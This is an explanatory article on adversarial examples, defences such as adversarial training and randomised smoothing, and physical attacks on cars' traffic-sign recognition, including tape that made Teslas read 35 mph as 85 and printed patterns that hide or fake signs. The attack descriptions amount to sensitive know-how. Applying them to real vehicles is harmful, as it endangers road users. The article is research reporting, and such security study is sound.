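Researchers also disagree about what the fragile cues are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of features that people use too, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the cues are. It concludes that a network can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as natural features. This limits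 the claim that the cues are useful, but it doesn't contradict the experiment, which was about labelling pictures.

The most recent explanation is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per input number, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. They asked how much of this space a network confidently assigns to one category. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until a network gave them, for example, more than 90% confidence for "cat". They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images spread out in:

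dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies in a single direction, and it equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction. The result was about 10 for real photographs of one category and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network accepted. Most of the accepted images looked like noise to people.

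A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a photo of a dog is always close to a picture the network would label a cat. In a simplified model with smooth, egg-shaped regions, the average squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region gained dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, had the same weakness, and its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

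The correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness, since better training could change both. Each search also began with noise and stopped as soon as the confidence was high enough, so the images probably kept much of that noise, which would raise the measured dimension.

These accounts mostly answer different questions and can be true together. The linear account describes how small shifts add up, while the experiment with mislabelled pictures gives a reason why networks are sensitive to shifts in those directions. That experiment is the strongest evidence of the group because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

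### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training changes what the training program tries to minimise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the task as:

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner part is an attack that searches, for each training picture x with the correct label y, for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L without changing any colour value by more than a fixed limit, usually 8 steps out of 255. The outer part adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimize that maximum loss.

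No one can calculate exactly which allowed perturbation raises a large network's loss the most, so the usual program approximates it. It starts from a random perturbation and takes ten small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling back any value that passes the limit after each step. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly and repeats the attack on the next pictures.

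In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by a single attack step. This cut its error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Its error rate on attacked digits stayed between 86% and 91%, much as the worked example would suggest, since random shifts hardly change the score.

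With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The method also needs far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million artificial ones for their best network.

Networks that learn to ignore fragile cues also become less accurate on unaltered pictures. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues indicate that these cues are useful, and if so, a network that ignores them loses real information. In Bunzel's comparison, the average loss of accuracy rose from 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories and the same limit on perturbations. The loss is not inevitable in principle, because Ilyas and colleagues describe simple artificial data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although only adversarial training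 produces such a classifier.

Models that combine images and language face the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) traces part of the accuracy loss to changes in the deep layers during adversarial training. Its method improved on an earlier hardening method by 10.8% on unaltered pictures and 4.4% on attacked ones, averaged over 16 tests. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training from the start instead of adding it to a finished model, and raised robustness on ImageNet by about 20% over the previous best such models.

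### Current scores

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. Most researchers measure it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper limit, because someone may later find a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 network with 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison has since met a stronger attack, and RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, behind the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Another defence on the list fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

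*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that scores higher on AutoAttack but is not on the list. The table gives the best figures on three common tests.

| Test and largest allowed shift | Network | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
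| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best ImageNet figure is probably higher than the one in the table, because the RobustBench ranking that Bunzel used does not include a network reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). That network was trained on a huge collection of web images and beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points.

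On CIFAR-10, the score of the best-known early defence, from 2018, was 44.04%, so researchers have gained about 30 points since. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict in 2024 how far more computing could take this. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The curve levelled off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the team's estimate for people, who also misread some of the attacked pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the team's best network required. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of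 the time.

The forecast assumed the training method and the family of networks that were standard in 2024. Wu and colleagues used a different design, the vision transformer, and trained it for longer. They gained about one point over the 2024 record on attacked pictures and two points on unaltered ones. So far, changing the design has not improved results enough to suggest that the forecast was too pessimistic.

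### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a particular picture, no perturbation within a stated size can change the label, even one from an attack that no one has invented yet.

One way to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's answer is to replace each input number with a range, such as its value plus or minus 8 steps, and calculate the lowest and highest values that each later part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the input ranges can alter the answer. The calculated ranges usually widen from layer to layer, so for a large network the proof often fails even when no successful attack exists.

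Proofs of this kind have come with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10. The strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is nearly exact, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. RobustBench cites the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defence with a concrete guarantee. The system adds fresh random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has a typical size of σ and a share p of the copies gets the winning label, the label is safe against any perturbation whose total size is below

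R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. "Total size" here means the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, that allows a shift of about 0.01 each. The system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability and not with certainty.

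A sticker easily exceeds this limit. If it covers 5% of the picture and shifts each value under it by 0.5, the total size of the change is about 6.2, more than ten times what the certificate covers. The network may still give the same label, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### From small changes to stickers

Adversarial training has the same limitation, because the inner attack searches only the perturbations its designers allow. If each colour value can change by at most 8 steps, the network trains on faint changes spread over the whole picture. A black sticker on a white letter changes the values under it by up to 255 steps, so the network never encounters anything like it in training.

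*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that one of the hardened networks in its tests labelled 90.06% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.14% under the usual attack, which makes faint changes, and to 7.4% when the attacker could instead give any colour to 20 of the picture's 1,024 pixels.

Training a network on the kind of change an attacker will make helps it resist the attack. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), three network designs trained against changes to a few pixels kept between 58.9% and 78.6% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 pixels. A simpler version of the training, which used a single attack step, left the same designs with less than 1% accuracy. Even the higher figures may be too high, because the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduced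 another network trained against few-pixel changes to 31.9% accuracy.

A sticker is a connected patch and usually covers a larger area than twenty scattered pixels. To protect a sign classifier against stickers, developers would have to include patches with realistic sizes, positions and lighting in the attacks used to train it. The network would then be more resistant to similar patches, but a poster over the whole sign could still fool it.

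## Altered signs tested on cars already on sale

A strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long made two production Teslas read a 35 mph speed limit sign as 85. The finding comes from McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which describes 18 months of work by researchers at the computer security company. ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

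Both cars were 2016 Teslas with the company's first generation of driver assistance hardware, which used a Mobileye camera system to read signs. The researchers first used a webcam and their own classifier to design four stickers that made the classifier misread a 35 sign. Similar stickers fooled the Teslas almost at once. The team then used fewer and fewer stickers until only the tape lengthening the middle bar of the 3 was left. The lab classifier had still read the sign correctly with stickers in random places or with part of the sign covered, so the cars' camera was easier to fool.

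Tesla's Speed Assist feature let the driver tap a lever twice to set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the camera misread the taped sign as 85 mph, the cruise control took that as its target and the car began to accelerate. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. According to McAfee, the trick seemed to work only the first time the driver double-tapped the lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by the full 50 mph, which doesn't match McAfee's account. The fault lay partly in the network, which misread a clear picture, and partly in the cruise control, which used a limit 50 mph too high based only on the camera's reading.

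Mobileye replied that the tape could fool a human driver too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving. The company told Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving test*, that self-driving cars would also rely on other sources, such as maps. McAfee's evidence that people read the sign correctly is thin. Many who saw it didn't notice the alteration, but neither would someone who misread the number as 85. Still, few drivers would speed up to 85 on a road that looks like a 35 mph zone.

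McAfee also tried the tape on one 2020 car with the latest version of Mobileye's camera and could not fool it, but described this testing as very limited. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in the affected generation of hardware. Its newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed limit signs at all.

McAfee's team had turned to speed limit signs because cars did not yet brake for stop signs when its research ended in 2019. Some now do. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) describes field tests of a Tesla function that stops the car for stop signs and traffic lights. Hiding a stop sign from a car's system could therefore have more direct consequences today.

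### Printed signs on a desert track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car supplier Harman had already fooled a production car the year before. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), they describe a transfer attack on the car's sign reader, without naming the make. They expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to work on the car, so they needed an easy way to discard the bad ones before printing.

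The researchers showed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to the side. They then ran the photos through a second classifier that they had not used to design the patterns. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the positions where it read the clean sign correctly. The team picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up along a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while the researchers recorded its readings from its internal data network.

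Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. Because all the printed signs had already passed two rounds of selection, this figure is a poor estimate of how often such patterns transfer. It is a reasonable guide to the threat from a patient attacker, who could select signs in the same way.

The count includes some signs that froze the car's sign reader for about a minute, which the team had not expected and could not explain. The team counted an attack as a failure when the car showed no reading, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. A study of attacks meant to hide signs would count the same outcome as a success.

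### Four cars and three published attacks

Tests on one or two models can't show how common the weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large comparison, for which a team mostly at the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four recent cars. The paper lists five models: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One is a decoy that the researchers added under an agreement with the manufacturers, and they call the four cars they tested C1 to C4.

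C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which gave the team five functions to attack. The team tried three published hiding attacks: the detector version of RP2 and those from *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. No one had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three after consulting the original researchers. It computed each pattern on two research detectors, versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector and function.

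The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on the empty roof of a parking structure, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or while passing a 25 mph sign. The speed limit signs were judged later because these cars display a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign. All the cars showed the unaltered signs on every run.

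| Hiding attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful attacks each hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. This was surprising for RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate. C2 still read the 25 mph sign every time. Wang and colleagues could only guess at the reason. For example, the manufacturer might have tuned the stop sign function to avoid false alarms, or might be using an older network.

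The attack with the best published record failed on all four cars, although its inventors had used it to fool a 2021 car. They confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on that car only once.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works on 63% of drives would still fail all three about 5% of the time. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 failed drives out of 90, which leaves little doubt that these patterns rarely worked on these cars under these conditions.

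It is less clear how far the result applies to other cars. The paper estimates that the result applies to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes all sales of the five brands, one of which the team did not test, and treats a single model as representative of its whole brand.

Map data can't be why the attacks failed, because no map lists temporary signs on a roof. Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence that manufacturers check the camera's reading against another source, as Mobileye had suggested future cars would. The websites and manuals of 12 of the 13 brands that advertise sign recognition mentioned only the camera.

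### Cars that remember a sign

The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are not fully comparable because the original papers counted video frames in which a research detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. The difference matters because some cars need to detect a sign only briefly.

The team discovered this by showing a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removing the sign, waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then driving past the spot where it had been. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit on passing, just as they would have with a real sign there. This happened on every run, even after a minute. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the sign together with its location and deletes it only after passing. C1 showed no such memory. Ordinary tracking software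 typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

Remembering detected signs is useful in normal traffic, where a lorry may block the view of a stop sign that the car detected a moment earlier. It also makes hiding attacks harder, because the pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance has to succeed 20 times in a row:

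0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance fails 90% of the time, so the probability that it fails at every chance is also 0.9²⁰. It therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The much weaker attack succeeds on 88% of drives, compared with 12% for the much stronger one. A pattern would need a 96.6% success rate at each chance to hide the sign on half of all drives.

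| Chances to detect the sign | Hiding attack, 90% per chance | Appearing attack, 10% per chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The number of chances depends on the car's speed and on how long the system needs to detect a sign before storing it. One second, the shortest time the team tried, was enough in the experiment. A car at 5 mph takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 metres, so 20 chances is a reasonable figure for the rooftop tests if the car can detect a sign from that far away. At 30 mph the same distance takes 3.4 seconds, and the 90% hiding attack would work on about 70% of drives. The low test speed may therefore have made the signs easier for the cars to detect, and the same patterns might work more often on a real road.

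Some systems need much less than a second to register a sign, however. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes an attack in which a drone projects fake signs to fool an off-the-shelf Mobileye unit. A display of 100 milliseconds was enough, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, and many people would miss a sign that brief. A car that stored signs this quickly would have more than 30 chances to read a sign over 45 metres at 30 mph, so the hiding attack would almost never work.

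The 20 chances in the example are also not independent, because successive views of a sign look much alike. If all 20 views were practically identical, the hiding attack would work on 90% of drives and the appearing attack on 10%, and memory would make no difference. Real drives probably fall between full independence and identical views. In the rooftop tests, every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. This suggests that a given pattern either fools a given network or doesn't, although independent chances with very high or very low odds could produce the same results.

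Spatial memory can't fully explain why attacks failed. C1 had no spatial memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, did have it. Some of the networks probably resisted the patterns.

### Estimating success over a whole drive

Few researchers can borrow four cars, so Wang and colleagues devised formulas that estimate the effect of memory from tests on research detectors. They divide the approach to the sign into n stretches of road and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The estimated success rates over a whole drive are:

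Hiding attack: SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

Appearing attack: SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

with k = d / (n × v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the detector normally finds the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. The exponent k is therefore the number of chances in each stretch. If the success rate is the same everywhere and there are 20 chances in total, the formulas give the results in the example above.

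The formulas are more useful when an attack works well at some distances and badly at others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RP2 hid the sign from the detector it targeted in all frames at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The average over six such stretches was 56.8%. At 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 15% if storing a sign takes one second, and about 2% if it takes half a second. Because the formula multiplies the rates together, one weak stretch lowers the whole result, so an average over frames can make a hiding attack look far better than it is.

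The paper averages its estimates over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over storage times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. The next table compares these estimates with the plain averages over frames. The "other detectors" are six research models that the attacks did not target.

| Hiding attack | Target detector, frames | Target detector, whole drive | Other detectors, frames | Other detectors, whole drive |
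|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

For appearing attacks, the estimates move in the opposite direction. On the detector that *Seeing isn't Believing* targeted, its hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack. But over a whole drive, the estimate is 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. On the other detectors, the estimates are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

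Memory also makes some refinements of appearing attacks almost useless. Adding the nested patterns from *Seeing isn't Believing* to an RP2 poster raised its average success rate across frames from under 70% to over 80%, but raised its estimated success rate over a whole drive only from 98.2% to 100%.

These formulas still multiply the chances as if they were independent, so they probably exaggerate the effect of memory. They also don't cover attacks that turn one sign into another, such as McAfee's tape. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks on their cars, but they point out that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign; otherwise it has to work when the car first detects the sign, from much further away.

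### A later test with fake signs

The rooftop tests covered only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested appearing attacks on cars from two leading brands. Its program, DiffSign, uses an AI image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art. It adjusts each picture until a research detector labels it as a particular sign, while steering it away from features people would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

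The researchers drove each car past the printed pictures ten times per set-up, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. One picture made the car display a 5 km/h speed limit, and another made it display a "Children Crossing" sign. The attack worked in 97% of all runs.

Such a high rate fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks, but the new patterns were also better at fooling detectors. In simulated scenes, DiffSign's fake stop signs fooled eight research detectors 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. Because the two car studies used different patterns, we can't tell from them how much of the difference between 97% and 6.67% is due to memory.

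People were much harder to fool. Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, and 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. However, only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might well find it odd.

The team also generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people and to a detector. When the word "STOP" was missing, people recognised 19% of the signs and the detector recognised 82%. The detector recognised 62% of the signs without the octagonal shape and 69% of those without the red colour. People depended most on the word, and the detector on shape and colour, so an attacker can leave out the word and the detector will still recognise most of the signs.

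On the real cars, the researchers recorded only what appeared on the displays. They used a simulator to test whether a fake sign would affect driving. A DiffSign stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, but three older types of pattern never did. The researchers attribute this to the detector recognising the older patterns only at close range, when the car had too little time to react.

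### Incidents on public roads

As of December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported any crash caused by a deliberately altered sign. One could still have happened without anyone recognising the cause, especially if the tape or sticker was gone before investigators looked at the sign. Crash databases may also contain cases that were never in the news.

McAfee's head of threat research, Steve Povolny, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to try this before truly autonomous vehicles existed. Such vehicles now exist, and Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The man in that article has attacked Waymo's cars about 30 times since September 2026. His reported methods require no knowledge of neural networks. Police say he has blocked the robotaxis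 with his own car and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them.

The nearest thing to an appearing attack on a public road was a prank. An influencer in Los Angeles stood at the roadside in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, and a Waymo car stopped, as the Hungarian motoring site Vezess describes in *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024). The shirt was not an adversarial example, because people could see a stop sign on it too. The car's detector labelled the design correctly, but the software then treated the printed picture as a real traffic sign.

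## How cars read ordinary, undamaged signs

Cars often display the wrong speed limit on roads where nobody has tampered with the signs. In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation that supplies ratings to insurers, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. The best of the three got about one in ten speed limit changes wrong, and the worst about one in four.

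Thatcham was testing intelligent speed assistance, which the EU has required in every new car since July 2024. The system displays the current limit, warns drivers who exceed it and, in some cars, also holds the speed down. It finds the limit using some combination of a camera, a digital map and satellite positioning. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car.

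| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Distance-based accuracy is the share of the route on which the car displays the right limit. Event-based accuracy is the share of changes of limit after which it displays the new one. Suppose a 10-mile route has ten changes, and a car misses two of them, displaying the old limit for a quarter of a mile each time before it corrects itself:

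Distance-based accuracy: (10 − 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 95%

Event-based accuracy: (10 − 2) / 10 = 80%

The gap between the two figures depends on how long the errors last. In the example, the limit changes every mile on average and each error lasts a quarter of that distance. Dividing the share of distance with the wrong limit (5%) by the share of missed changes (20%) gives this fraction. The same calculation puts the average error at about a third of the average distance between changes for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. The Tesla missed changes almost twice as often as the BMW but seems to have corrected its errors sooner. This calculation assumes that every error begins at a missed change, although a car can also pick up a wrong limit between changes, for instance from a sign on a side road.

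Thatcham did not penalise cars for updating up to two seconds late, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The organisation estimates that the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars, so others may do better or worse.

Neither measure accounts for how far off the displayed limit was. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Signs for 5 or 10 mph are common in British car parks, so the cameras may have correctly read some signs that did not apply to the road, but this is unlikely to explain the 100 mph limit.

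Such errors matter most when cruise control acts on them, as it did with McAfee's taped sign, because the car may then brake or accelerate sharply. Fleetpoint reports that Al-Ani suggests filtering out any reading that is not a recognised speed limit in the country. The filter would be easy to add and would remove the strangest errors, but it would not catch a reading of 60 in a 40 zone.

### The EU's approval test

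A car that misses a quarter of all speed limit changes can still meet the EU's main accuracy requirement, because that requirement is based on distance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a car to recognise a new numerical limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign, and to complete a drive of about 250 miles on public roads. To pass this drive under the annex adopted in June 2021, the car must have the right limit on 90% or more of the whole route. It must also reach 80% on each type of road taken separately: urban, non-urban and motorway. The MG's 91.3% would narrowly pass, although Thatcham did not drive an official test route.

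The official conditions are also fairly easy. The requirement covers only signs that are not significantly damaged or faded, or obscured by foliage, snow or dirt. It applies only when the car has a clear view of the sign for at least a second, and not in fog, heavy rain or blinding sunlight. The manufacturer and the testers agree on an outline of the route beforehand.

A separate test uses at least three different speed limit signs that are not on the car's map. It checks that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks, and it prevents manufacturers from relying on a stored map alone.

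Thatcham wants regulators to add event-based accuracy to the approval test. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90%, which only the BMW would have reached. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety stars, previously checked speed assistance on a 60-mile drive and a test track. It rated the systems in the 2024 MG ZS and BMW 5 Series "adequate". Autocar reports that Euro NCAP's new programme will cover around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries.

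The European Commission says in the regulation's preamble that the system need not interpret speed limits better than an average human driver. This would be a sensible benchmark if anyone had measured how well human drivers do on the same roads. Reports of Thatcham's test give no figure for human drivers, so the test doesn't show whether the cars did worse than people. A driver who misses a sign can often still estimate the limit from the houses, the width of the street or a school gate.

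### A sign for 30 that became 50

Tesla's supervised driving system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested it in and around Brussels from 20 to 22 July 2026. Tesla then called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

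The group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km in dry weather. According to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, the main part of the test consisted of 59 passes over 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29, or 55%. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives an average speed of 44 km/h for those stretches, which Auto.cz explains is the average of the highest speed on each stretch.

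The driver had not set the car to exceed the speed limit. The system had a setting that let the car exceed it by a chosen percentage, and the group had set this to zero. The group had also switched off a function that adapts the maximum speed to the surroundings.

On about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, the car gave the driver the wrong limit. In many cases, the screen briefly displayed 30 as the sign the car had just read, then displayed 50 as the limit in force, and the car based its speed on the 50. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the change came a few seconds later, without a new sign. The group also drove the same routes in a Citroën C3 with ordinary traffic sign recognition, which read every sign correctly and kept displaying 30.

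The Citroën's result makes it unlikely that the signs were hard to read, and the Tesla's screen is stronger evidence of this. The Tesla's network read the number correctly, but later software replaced that number. More training on pictures of signs might help a network that misreads McAfee's taped sign, but it would not help a car that already reads the sign correctly.

Some signs also require knowledge of local rules. The Belgian signs for residential zones and cycle streets show no number, so a car has to recognise the sign and apply the correct limit, which is 20 km/h in a residential zone and 30 km/h in a cycle street. The Tesla exceeded 20 km/h in 5 of 12 residential zones and displayed too high a limit in two thirds of the 12. It did not display the right limit on any of six cycle streets. After researchers in Australia used Tesla's system for 100 days, the University of Queensland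 (2026) reported similar trouble with school zones and other limits that apply only at certain times. Even a car that reads these signs correctly needs the time of day to determine whether the limit applies.

### Weighing the camera against the map

The Belgian results do not show where the 50 came from. It could have come from an outdated map or from a default limit for towns. Built-up areas in Belgium normally have a limit of 50, except in Brussels, where the general rule is 30, as the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains. The EU regulation allows a system to use the limit that is more common across a country's regions if it would otherwise have to identify the region it is in. That might justify a wrong limit on a street without signs, but not dropping a limit that the car has just read from a sign.

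Whatever happened in the Tesla, any system with two sources needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose the camera reads 30, the map lists 50, and these are the only two possible limits and equally likely beforehand. The developers assume that the camera is right 95% of the time and the map 90%. They can then compare the two explanations:

Limit is 30, so the map is wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

Limit is 50, so the camera is wrong: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

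The probability of 30 is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%, so the software displays 30. If the developers instead assume that the map is right 99% of the time, the probability of 30 drops to about 16% and the software displays 50.

Giving the map much more weight than the camera would have helped against McAfee's tape, because a map with the correct limit of 35 would have overruled the camera's reading of 85. But where the map is out of date, the same weighting makes the software discard a correct camera reading. A map that is right on 99% of a country's roads may still be wrong throughout a district that has just lowered its limits. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, so a new limit could be missing for months.

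A camera-led system displays the last limit it read until it reads another. This works well for roadworks and new zones, but if a lorry hides a sign, the old limit may stay on the display until the camera reads the next sign. A car that starts in the middle of a zone may not pass a sign for some time.

A map-heavy system starts with the limit stored for the road and uses the camera to confirm or correct it. It can supply a limit on a street without signs and reject a reading from a nearby exit lane. But it needs an accurate position, because an error of a few metres can make it place the car on a parallel road with a different limit. A map error can also make every car with that map get the same street wrong every day, whereas a camera that misreads a sign may read it correctly once the light changes.

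The Model Y in Thatcham's test seems to have depended a good deal on its map. Al-Ani said it struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs, which can flicker on camera. TomTom's *Speed Limit Maps* states that systems using maps, alone or with other sensors, perform best in safety ratings. TomTom sells such maps, but its general point is plausible, since a good map covers many of the situations in which a camera sees no sign.

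One proposed solution is that real signs "should always take precedence" over other inputs, a principle in a draft of the EU regulation that the European Transport Safety Council published with tracked changes. A car following this rule would have kept the Tesla's display at 30 in Brussels, but it would also have accepted McAfee's 85. A more cautious design could use the lower limit for cruise control when the sign and another input disagree, and tell the driver about the conflict. The EU regulation already requires a question mark beside an assumed limit when the system has no reading.

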